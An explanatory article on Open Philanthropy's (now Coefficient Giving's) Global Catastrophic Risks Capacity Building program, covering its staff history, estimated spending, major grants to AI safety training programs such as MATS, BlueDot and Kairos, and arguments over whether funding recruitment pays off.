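# Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program

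## What is the program, who has run it and how much has it spent?

Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building is a grantmaking program at Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The program pays to recruit, train and connect people who work, or might later work, on preventing disasters that could affect all of humanity. It began as a way to grow one part of the effective altruism movement, and its staff now concentrate on risks from advanced AI.

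A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe or irreversible harm to people on a global scale. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a Coefficient Giving web page about one of its funds, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Loss of control over advanced AI would be another. Capacity building, also called field-building, means increasing the number, skill and connections of the people who address such a problem. Direct work is research, policy or engineering aimed at the risk itself.

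Running a summer school for would-be AI safety researchers is capacity building, while doing AI safety research is direct work. Many projects are both, since a student on a research fellowship may well write a useful paper while learning. The program's staff discussed this overlap in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a request for proposals (a public call for applications that describes what a funder wants to support). They wrote that the money was not primarily for direct work, but that they expected many grants to include both direct work and capacity building. Transformative AI here means AI that changes civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

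The program's older names refer to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to care a great deal about catastrophes because human extinction would leave no future to improve, but people who aren't longtermists can also want to prevent a pandemic.

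### How a grant gets made

Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants, but the money usually comes from other funders, most often Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A typical record is Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)*. Open Philanthropy "recommended" $990,000 to the Effective Ventures Foundation USA to help the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community, set up on its own. Good Ventures lists the award among its grants and labels it as part of the capacity-building program.

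Good Ventures is no longer Coefficient Giving's only large funder. Alexander Berger reported in the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes several ways that grants start. Some start as outside proposals, which the investigator often reshapes, and some are renewals for past grantees. Others start with staff, who spot a gap, look for a founder and help that person start an organization to fill it. This last approach takes far more staff time per dollar, but the AI teams have been moving toward it because applications were not filling some of the gaps they cared about most.

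By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, fewer than before, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. This leaves a lot to individual judgment. In a spring 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving said grantmakers on its catastrophic-risk teams were each responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year.

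### The teams next door

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that hers is one of the organization's three major teams working on AI risk. The team had 11 staff, a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per staff member.

The technical AI safety team pays for research into making AI systems behave safely. According to Berger, its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The AI governance and policy team pays for work on the rules and institutions around AI. The capacity-building team tries to bring people into both fields. Bergal spent half her time on technical AI safety grants when she arrived in 2021. She later moved to capacity building full-time because she thought that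 team had several times the impact.

Effective Giving & Careers is a separate program, but its former name makes it easier to confuse with the capacity-building program. It was called "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)", while the capacity-building program was called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" (Basnak and Snowden, 2025). Effective Giving & Careers began in July 2022 and mostly funds groups that raise money for highly effective charities. These groups received about 71% of the $28 million it had committed by March 2025. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) put the program's total at more than $30 million over 60-odd grants, so in nearly four years it had spent a fraction of what the capacity-building team spent in 2025 alone.

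The two programs overlap in their work on careers. Effective Giving & Careers received 474 applications to its first open call for organizations that help people into high-impact jobs. Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 applicants through that fund and expected its other funds to support up to 16 more.

### From a part-time job to a team of eleven

Supporting the effective altruism community was at first a part-time job at Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead held it until Claire Zabel took over.

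Sources differ on when Zabel took over the team. In a March 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she gave the date as early 2019, but her staff biography on Coefficient Giving's website, *Claire Zabel*, gives her tenure as 2018 to 2024. Her post was written closer to the events, though a gradual handover would account for both dates. She was previously a research analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator.

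Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined Zabel in 2020. Rose had been director of engineering at an educational technology company, according to Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose*. Bergal joined in 2021, making a team of four, and the team was still that size when Zabel wrote her post. By then she thought she should have hired more people, faster. She also hoped that with more good grantmakers the team could double its giving "several more times".

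The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of longtermist projects. Beckstead was running the Future Fund by then, and Zabel had pointed her readers to its open call eight months earlier. Also in November, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that the organization was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those for effective altruism community growth. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people whom the Future Fund's failure had left short of money. Karnofsky lifted the pause in January 2023 but set a higher standard for longtermist grants.

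The program took its present name the same year, dropping the references to effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy's web page for the program, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, gives the former name without explaining the change, but the program's stated goal had also changed. In 2022 Zabel described the goal as increasing the number of people motivated and well placed to work on longtermist priorities. By about May 2024 the goal on the page was to increase the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events, with a special focus on biosecurity and advanced AI.

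Given the timing, FTX may have had something to do with the name change. If so, the work changed less than the name did. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving still said that its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund supports projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

Zabel's tenure ended in 2024, after two years in which she also oversaw the biosecurity team. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy listed eight people on the capacity-building program, with Rose and Stern as program officers. Rose is now program director and oversees the grantmaking. Zabel stayed in the organization and in 2025 launched a team for "short timelines", the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Her team looks for projects that would be especially useful in that case, while the older AI teams divide their work by subject and plan for both early and late arrival.

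In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Berger said this was because the organization was now working with many donors. The capacity-building team kept its name through this second change, but the organization rearranged its grants into new funds, which has made the program's spending harder to follow.

### What it has spent

No complete series of annual spending figures has been published. Zabel and Bergal each gave figures for some years, and the running total on the old program page helps fill the gap between them.

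| Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million | commitments, Zabel |
| 2020 | about $26 million | commitments, Zabel |
| 2021 | about $60 million | commitments, Zabel |
| 2022, to March | over $65 million | commitments, Zabel |
| April 2022 to May 2024 | up to roughly $180 million | running total, less the amounts above |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | roughly $90 million | growth in the running total |
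| 2025, whole year | over $150 million | grants, Bergal |

Zabel warned that a few unusually large grants accounted for much of the early 2022 figure, that some terms were not yet settled, and that other grantmakers would distribute a small part of the money. She also thought money was a poor measure of what the team achieved, because she estimated that the best tenth of its grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

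The two middle estimates come from subtraction. Open Philanthropy showed a total of more than $350 million and 1,080 grants in about May 2024, and more than $440 million and 1,270 grants a year later. Subtracting the roughly $168 million that Zabel had reported for 2019 to March 2022 from the first total leaves about $180 million for the following 26 months. The true figure may be lower, since the running total may include grants from before 2019, or higher if some grants had not yet been posted. Either way, the program spent roughly $80 million a year, which is more than in 2021 but far below the pace of early 2022. The doublings that Zabel hoped for did not come on schedule, probably because of the FTX pause and the higher bar for grants after it, though the totals alone can't confirm this.

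Coefficient Giving's totals offer a second way to estimate the team's 2024 giving. It committed $168 million that year across technical AI safety, security and field-building. The technical team accounted for $46 million, which leaves $122 million for security and field-building. If "field-building" there means this team's work, the team probably gave near $100 million. The same subtraction for 2025 ($351 million less $157 million) leaves $194 million, which is consistent with Bergal's figure of over $150 million.

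### Why the published totals disagree

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy credited the program with more than 1,310 grants and $500 million. In April 2026 the page for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund, which lists Rose as the team, showed more than 250 grants and $400 million. The fund and the program are different, so the lower figures do not mean that the program's totals fell.

The two collections are different. Coefficient Giving describes the newer fund as being for cross-cutting work outside its two main catastrophic-risk funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. The capacity-building team's AI grants would naturally belong in Navigating Transformative AI.

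It is less clear how the $500 million was divided. The average grant was about $380,000 in the old total and about $1.6 million in the new one. The new fund may have kept the large grants to institutions while the many small ones to students and organizers went elsewhere, or it may have taken in large grants that the old program never made. The totals are consistent with both explanations. The two totals can't be added to get $900 million, because that would count an unknown number of grants twice.

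Even the older total did not cover only one team's decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* lists a grant of nearly $1.8 million under the program but names the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator. Open Philanthropy also changed some labels later. Its *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* describes a July 2022 award now listed under a program name that was not yet in use. A commitment in Zabel's sense may cover several years of payments, so her annual figures may not match the cash grantees received in those years.

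### A smaller part of a much larger budget?

All this spending looks small compared with Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026. In its spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving estimated that the year's grants for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks would total around $1 billion, and it listed the capacity-building team among five that were recruiting. In a May recruiting post for its AI teams, it expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors.

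By September the plan had grown again, and Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It had committed $352 million of that in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Biosecurity had received at least another $150 million. The organization said it was hurrying mainly because transformative AI might come soon and because a wave of new philanthropic money might follow, which grantees could use well only if they had already grown. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives similar reasons about growth and future donors for the organization's global health giving, and adds that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to spend faster.

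Coefficient Giving did not break the 2026 figure down by team, so the capacity-building program's share is unknown. In 2025 the program gave about $150 million, a little over 40% of the total for AI safety, security and field-building. The same amount would be at most 15% of the 2026 total. The team has very likely grown too, but the largest new commitments that Coefficient Giving announced in September were for research organizations. One of these was $160 million, about as much as the capacity-building team is known to have given in all of 2025.

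## What has it paid for?

The capacity-building program has paid for student clubs, online courses and summer research fellowships that bring people into AI safety, and for small grants that support them while they look for a job. In its early years it often funded students and organizers individually. Since 2024 it has passed much of that work to a few organizations and given them far larger grants. One of the largest went to Kairos, a nonprofit that brings people into AI safety. In 2026 Kairos announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

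Other Open Philanthropy teams have also paid to train people, so a grant's purpose doesn't show which team made it. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists ERA's 2025 AI fellowships under capacity building, but $461,069 for Training for Good, which included its EU Tech Policy Fellowship, under AI risk. It lists funding for the early cohorts of MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, under AI risk, but a 2024 award, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, under capacity building. The table covers only the capacity-building team's grants.

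| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | student groups, training, workshops and new projects, over two years | $50 million | 2026 | Kairos |
| BlueDot Impact | general support over three years | $25,649,888 | after August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Constellation | programs and operating expenses | $16,750,000 | about 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Atlas Fellowship | scholarships, a summer program and general support | $8,800,000 in three grants | to 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
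| University Organizer Fellowship | pay for people who run student groups | about $5,873,322 | 2022–2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS Research | sixth and seventh cohorts | $3,382,029 | June 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | AI fellowships | about $2,344,072 | 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Undergraduate scholarships | degrees in the US and UK | about $2,231,208 | June 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| Global Challenges Project | student workshops on AI and biotechnology | $441,000 | after March 2023 | Good Ventures |

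### First contact

The University Organizer Fellowship paid people to run or support student groups, part-time or full-time, at any university. Organizers did not have to be students or have a particular university in mind when they applied. The Centre for Effective Altruism had run a similar program before. When Bergal announced the new fellowship, she said it would cover a much wider set of groups, including ones about AI safety, forecasting and rationality. Its organizers worked at universities as far apart as Brown, Chalmers, Boğaziçi and Ateneo de Manila.

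Open Philanthropy scaled back the fellowship in two steps. It first moved all funding for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. After December 31, 2024, it also stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants, whatever their group's subject, though graduate students and full-time organizers of other groups could still apply. The Centre for Effective Altruism welcomed the handover but acknowledged that such changes can confuse or disappoint organizers.

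Open Philanthropy took the second step in July 2025, when it closed the program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. The capacity-building team generally wanted to move its small-grant programs elsewhere, but until then it had seen no clear candidate to fund these groups. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which combines money with mentorship. Covarrubias and Topaz expected a smaller organization to give student organizers more tailored support than Open Philanthropy could, and said the standard for entry would stay much the same.

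Kairos started in mid-2024, and its October 2024 grant for supporting AI safety groups was $886,285, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*, part of a site that reproduces Coefficient Giving's grant records. Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve when it announced the $50 million. That sum is more than eight times the total recorded for the old organizer fellowship from 2022 to 2024, but Kairos will also spend it on research training, workshops, an incubator for new nonprofits and a shared database of job candidates.

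In 2026 Kairos also took over the Global Challenges Project, which runs short workshops about risks from AI and biotechnology. Kairos expected to hold six in-person workshops between June and November, with about 30 people at each. It considers them the best way it knows to move people who have already come across the subject into full-time work, so they may matter more for these people than for newcomers. It plans new versions for mid-career people and for those interested in biosecurity.

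Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught a course at Stanford called "Preventing Human Extinction", and Open Philanthropy gave the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) $1.5 million over two years to build on it with student fellowships, research and a speaker series. Zabel investigated the grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, but Open Philanthropy listed it under the broad heading of global catastrophic risks. It listed only a separate $630,000 grant to SERI under capacity building. By 2024 Open Philanthropy had standing programs for people who wanted to develop university courses or translate web content about AI safety and effective altruism.

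Some of the money went to programs for people not yet at university. The Atlas Fellowship, for secondary school students, received $5 million for scholarships and a summer program, then $1.8 million and $2 million in general support. FABRIC, which runs summer camps for teenagers, later received $582,000 as an "exit grant", a final payment to cover about a year of operating costs while it looked for other funders. Open Philanthropy had supported it as recently as February 2024. A much smaller grant, of $39,000, funded in-person forecasting competitions between university students.

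Open Philanthropy also gave the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt three grants totaling about $7.3 million between December 2021 and May 2023, according to the list in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The list does not show which Open Philanthropy team made the grants, so they may not belong in the capacity-building program's total.

### Courses and research fellowships

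BlueDot Impact runs online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance. Its general support has grown quickly, and the stated purpose of that support has changed. Good Ventures recorded an early grant of $2,009,000 as work to grow and empower the effective altruism community. In August 2024 BlueDot received about $5 million over two years for courses meant to increase the impact of people's careers, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. By the time of the $25.6 million grant, BlueDot's mission was to build the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely, and its yearly support had risen from about $2.5 million to $8.5 million.

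Technical research takes practice in machine learning as well as the arguments and vocabulary a course can teach. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1 million in January 2025. It also gave about $140,000 to ML4Good, which runs in-person bootcamps around the world, to train early-career professionals.

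The next stage is usually a research fellowship, in which a newcomer works on a project under a more experienced researcher. ERA's 2025 grant paid for two such fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. Pivotal Research, which began as the Swiss program CHERI, received about $866,000 to guide undergraduate and graduate students through research on catastrophic risks. Smaller grants supported AI safety scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires ($77,000), a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago ($244,728) and the Future Impact Group's research mentorship in Oxford ($219,133).

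SPAR, which Kairos took over before the Global Challenges Project, has the most participants of these programs. Kairos says SPAR has grown fivefold since the takeover. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, compared with 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one applicant in twelve. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weak, though the number of strong ones had also risen. It had kept spending per participant low and now plans to spend more, including on research managers who will help less experienced mentors.

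### How MATS grew

In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger used MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) as his example of a program that grew from a small early grant. He wrote that the first grant, for $250,000, was made in 2019. The program was then a side project by students connected with SERI, who wanted to use the summer to train software engineers for AI safety work. It began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

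The 2019 grant probably wasn't for MATS under that name. Open Philanthropy first supported SERI in December 2019, which fits Berger's date, but its earliest award specifically for MATS appears to be from November 2021. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* describes that award as a $195,000 grant for a two-month program in which students would study alignment problems under a mentor.

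Later rounds cost far more:

- The second cohort received $1,008,127 in 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*.
- For the third, Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Another $1,538,000 went through the charity AI Safety Support, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*.
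- For the fourth, Open Philanthropy gave $428,942 through the Berkeley organization and made a separate grant to AI Safety Support.
- In November 2023 the Berkeley organization received another $2,641,368, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, and AI Safety Support received $732,631.

By mid-2024 the money was going directly to MATS Research, the program's own nonprofit. Grants for the cohorts and their research expenses from late 2021 to early 2025 total at least $14 million and possibly as much as $17 million, depending on whether some entries describe the same money. For example, Open Philanthropy recorded $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support in May 2024, and the $3.4 million award to MATS Research a month later could be a revised version of that grant. Entries for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research expenses may also overlap. Good Ventures'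 *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists $660,000, while another Open Philanthropy record lists $2,321,550 for a pair of grants.

MATS now takes about 100 fellows at a time and admits 4–7% of applicants. Ryan Kidd, who was raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, counted 446 alumni over three and a half years. He said MATS was well funded by Coefficient Giving, but he wanted to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 fellows each, at $40,800 per added fellow. He also wanted a third yearly cohort and a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

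The third cohort has gone ahead. MATS scheduled its first autumn program for September to December 2026, with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations. Fellows received $5,000 a month in autumn, plus a monthly compute budget of $8,000. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month of compute for technical work. A technical fellow who used the whole winter compute allowance would spend about $44,000 over twelve weeks, which is more than Kidd's estimate of the total cost of an added fellow. A cohort of the same size may therefore now need much more money.

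### Money for individuals

Of the team's three main programs for individuals, only career development and transition funding is still open. It pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study or a few months exploring a new career. People in any country and at any career stage can apply, and there is no fixed number of awards. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* sets a six-week target for reviewing proposals.

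Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement, each of at most 250 words. Their plans may be uncertain, but they have to explain how the activity would lead to a career that could reduce catastrophic risk. Staff also consider whether the grant would make a difference, and may turn down a promising person who has found equivalent support elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving describes past recipients who used the money in different ways. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree in machine learning after taking a BlueDot course. Robi Rahman had four months of part-time study and internships. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, spent a year moving into AI governance and later received a second grant for a PhD at Cambridge. Bryce Cai planned to study technical AI safety for three to six months, but was free to drop that plan and take an internship when a biosecurity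 group offered him one.

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving and BlueDot began several weeks of jointly evaluating these applications, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions. BlueDot, already a large grantee, was therefore helping its own funder assess applicants, some of whom may have taken BlueDot's courses.

The Century Fellowship was more generous and required a less definite plan. It gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development and, in the US, $14,050 a year for health insurance. For a fellow in the US, this came to at least $248,000 over the two years. Fellows could also get funding to start an organization with up to five full-time collaborators. Staff mainly judged the candidate and expected the plans to change.

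The fellowship closed to applicants in September 2023. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* attributes the closure mainly to the program's design rather than to the large changes in available funding that followed the collapse of FTX. Staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases, and that running a separate program for the exceptions wasn't a good use of their time.

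The undergraduate scholarship was for students who wanted to attend a leading American or British university but did not qualify there as domestic students. Open Philanthropy initially looked for applicants with exceptional academic merit and an interest in using their careers to do as much good as possible. Awards could cover all or part of the cost, depending on need and the strength of the application. The 2022 round cost about $2.2 million, and Open Philanthropy estimated the cost of another at about $2.4 million. By the third round, in 2023, it had raised its funding bar significantly. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* says the program is permanently closed and offers no awards to students who entered university in 2025 or later.

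Neither the scholarship totals nor the descriptions of the other two programs include a full count of recipients, so it is hard to calculate an average award or to know how typical the four career-transition stories are.

### Places to work and help with administration

Constellation, a shared workspace and research center in Berkeley, received one of the program's largest grants and connects several of the other projects. Bryce Cai's career grant included a week's visit there. In 2026, Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency for "generalists", people who can run projects and organizations rather than do research. Kairos now thinks AI safety has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers.

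Through the program, Open Philanthropy also offered the charity Effektiv Spenden up to $109,000 to lease an office in Berlin for two years.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) does less visible work. It gives university researchers services that would be difficult or impossible to get through their universities. An October 2023 grant for this was only $70,000 and was categorized under AI risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*. BERI has passed on far more money to other projects, including about $6.3 million for MATS. It also handled $210,000 in stipends for SERI's summer fellows in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and $400,000 for the 2022 program, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*. Since 2025 it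 has been the fiscal sponsor for Pathfinder's student groups, so they can receive money without setting up their own charities.

### How the open calls work

In 2021 Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals for outreach projects, mainly ones that engaged young people or produced and distributed content. Two newer calls have replaced it, one for AI and one for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism and related subjects. Applicants whose projects fitted the old call but fit neither new one can still use the team's general application.

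The AI call covers projects that bring new people into the field, support those already there or improve public discussion of transformative AI. Individuals and organizations can apply for anything from a small personal grant to several years of support. Besides training, Coefficient Giving will consider funding conferences, local meetups, books, documentaries, podcasts, shared offices and career advice like that offered by 80,000 Hours and Successif. Its staff had already funded several technical alignment programs and were open to more, but thought information security and compute governance (the oversight of the chips used to train AI) might be relatively neglected.

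The call is not mainly for direct work, so an academic lab is unlikely to get general funding for its research, though it might get money for a training program or workshop it hosts. University groups have a separate application route, and applicants whose projects also fit another team's call should apply there first. Staff may redirect an application, and they encourage people who are unsure about the rules to apply anyway.

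The other call covers conferences, workshops, internships, courses and retreats, online or in person. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* lists biosecurity and forecasting among the call's subjects. Both calls take applications on a rolling basis. For the AI call, Coefficient Giving expects to make most decisions within three months if applicants answer its questions promptly. Applicants can ask for a faster decision, but Coefficient Giving doesn't promise one.

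## Why pay for recruitment and training, and does it work?

People who defend this kind of spending usually start with the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the example of someone who can either spend a little time on direct work or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, the result is two careers of direct work minus the time spent persuading, which Bergal estimates as a gain of almost a factor of two.

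Capacity building works only if the direct work it displaces isn't worth too much and other people's career choices can be influenced. Bergal spends most of her post on career choices. She has no rigorous way to compare the value of direct work with that of capacity building, so she offers her intuition. She thinks many of the marginal hires at places like Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a capacity-building organization, and would do more good there. When she asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought those who did should strongly consider it.

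Direct work also recruits people, which complicates the comparison. Zabel argued in 2022 that good research raises smaller questions that newcomers can work on, a new organization creates jobs, and both make progress look possible. She thought high-quality direct work could bring people in as effectively as recruiting does. If so, when a researcher leaves to run a fellowship, the field loses the people their research would have attracted as well as the research itself.

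### The cost of one more person

Say a program costs C dollars and has N participants. A share s of them go on to work in the field, and a share c of those entrants would not have entered otherwise. Then:

cost per additional person = C / (N × s × c)

A hypothetical program spends $2 million training 50 people, and 40 of them (80%) enter the field. If 25% of those 40 would not have entered without the program, it added ten people at $200,000 each. If the share is only 10%, it added four at $500,000 each. The program could advertise an 80% placement rate in both cases. Its cost of $40,000 per participant is realistic, since Ryan Kidd estimated that adding a fellow to MATS costs $40,800.

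A program can count C, N and s but not c, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the program.

Even c may be too generous. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if the job would not have gone to someone equally good. This matters most for junior researchers. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, in a field that is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* similarly criticizes most programs for selecting and producing researchers when other kinds of talent are more neglected.

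The formula also leaves out speed. Replying to Thomas-Walters, Kidd said that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to recruit people who would never have entered the field otherwise. Suppose all 40 entrants in the invented program would have entered anyway, but each started six months sooner. The $2 million then buys 20 extra years of work at $100,000 each. Ten additional people with ten-year careers would supply 100 years at $20,000 each. Speeding people up therefore costs more per year of work, but it may be worth it if the next few years matter much more than later ones, as many people in AI safety think.

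### Spending money to save time

In her 2022 post, Zabel said her team had come to care more about "time-effectiveness" than cost-effectiveness, meaning it would often spend more money to get the same result with less of its own and its grantees' time. She gave several reasons. She already knew the main grantees well, and she would learn much less from a fifth evaluation of the same organization than from the first. The team's research suggested that its grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Much more money was also available for longtermist work, so extra scrutiny was less likely to change a decision.

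Zabel illustrated the trade-off with 80,000 Hours. Its career advising uses a lot of skilled people's time, while a scholarship mostly uses money. She thought programs like the scholarships did less good per dollar but could do more per hour of labor. She would have preferred to convert hours into dollars and add up the total cost, but she had no conversion rate she trusted.

Most of the mistakes she listed were forms of caution. Besides hiring too slowly, she thought she had:

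- asked grantees for too much information for too long
- been slow to move from judging existing projects to creating new ones
- not pushed hard enough for promising bets with little evidence behind them
- spread the team over too many projects

She put some of this down to worry about her reputation if a speculative grant went badly.

Her case for spending money freely depended on having plenty of it, and FTX collapsed eight months later. Staff time is still scarce, but Coefficient Giving's AI teams now often choose to spend more of it rather than more money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they closed one request for proposals to free staff for the slower work of finding founders.

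Zabel also worried about favoring what is easy to measure. Grantmakers earn praise for grants that reach very many people or involve famous names. On reflection, she leaned slightly toward more targeted work with a few exceptionally promising people, which produces less impressive figures. She expected the problem to get worse as the team grew and she had to rely more on metrics and on trust. Her worry is reasonable, but a team that also evaluates its grants less will find it harder to tell whether the unmeasured work is good.

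She did set one test, saying she would become a lot more pessimistic about much of the team's work if early signs of renewed growth in the EA and longtermist community didn't appear within a year or two. FTX collapsed during that period, so slow growth would not have shown much about the grants.

### Recruiting people who don't care about effective altruism

Zabel also changed her mind about what recruiters should say. In *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), she argued that recruiters worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She wrote the piece as a memo in July 2022 and published it in June 2023 as her own view rather than Open Philanthropy's.

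She argued that people who think a disaster is likely and close don't need a philosophical reason to want to stop it, because they and their families might die. Plenty of capable people find it off-putting to reason quantitatively about strangers, as effective altruists do, or to care about beings who may live millions of years from now, as longtermists do. She doubted that anyone starting from scratch would choose those ideas as the main way to recruit people to work on AI risk. She also felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement while hoping they would end up in one particular part of it.

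Zabel wanted a medium-sized shift toward recruiting people through concern about existential risk for a few years, while recruitment through effective altruism continued. The best counterargument she could think of was that few people then working full-time on AI or biological risks had come in through concern about existential risk alone. But recruiters had spent most of the previous decade introducing people to effective altruism first, which weakens this argument.

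Commenters raised several different objections. Jelle Donders argued that someone looking for the most useful thing to do will work on existential risk for as long as it is the top priority, while someone recruited only to that cause may not notice when priorities change. OllieBase suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had dropped their principles and just promoted good charities, they might have taken much longer to notice risks from AI. David Nash wanted Zabel to go further, since senior professionals in AI and biology tend to care more about their own field than about existential risk in general. Vanessa gave herself as an example of someone who had made AI risk her life's work without being a longtermist.

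In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), Barnes cited Zabel's post and the renaming of her team as signs of a wider move away from longtermism. He mildly opposed the move, which he thought might bring in more resources but harm the community's habits of reasoning and longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes.

Zabel seems to have been right about where recruits would come from. Bergal wrote in 2026 that before 2023 many more of the people doing important AI safety work had come to the field through effective altruism, and that people now more commonly encounter AI safety directly. Donders's worry is harder to check because it concerns what those people will do if the evidence changes.

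### What people say influenced them

The program's best-known evidence comes from two surveys that its own staff ran. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) describes the earlier one. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff or advisors thought likely to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. Each respondent got $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Staff and advisors weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so that some of the analysis could count influences on the most promising people more heavily.

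The answers spread impact much more evenly across projects than Rose had thought they might. She had considered it plausible that a handful of projects would have had more than 100 times the impact of the rest. When respondents described the few largest influences on them, about 40% of the credit went to organizations, 30% to conversations and other direct contact with people, 15% to books and other content, and 10% to groups and discussion platforms. University groups got 65–75% of the credit given to effective altruism groups, and the ones at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone got 40–55%. Respondents had first heard of these ideas at age 20 on average but thought 16 would have been better for them, which may help explain the program's interest in secondary school students.

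Rose acknowledged that these were mainly success stories. People the movement had put off entirely would not have been invited, and most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations and some promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organization that her team was funding.

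| Influence named in the top four | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
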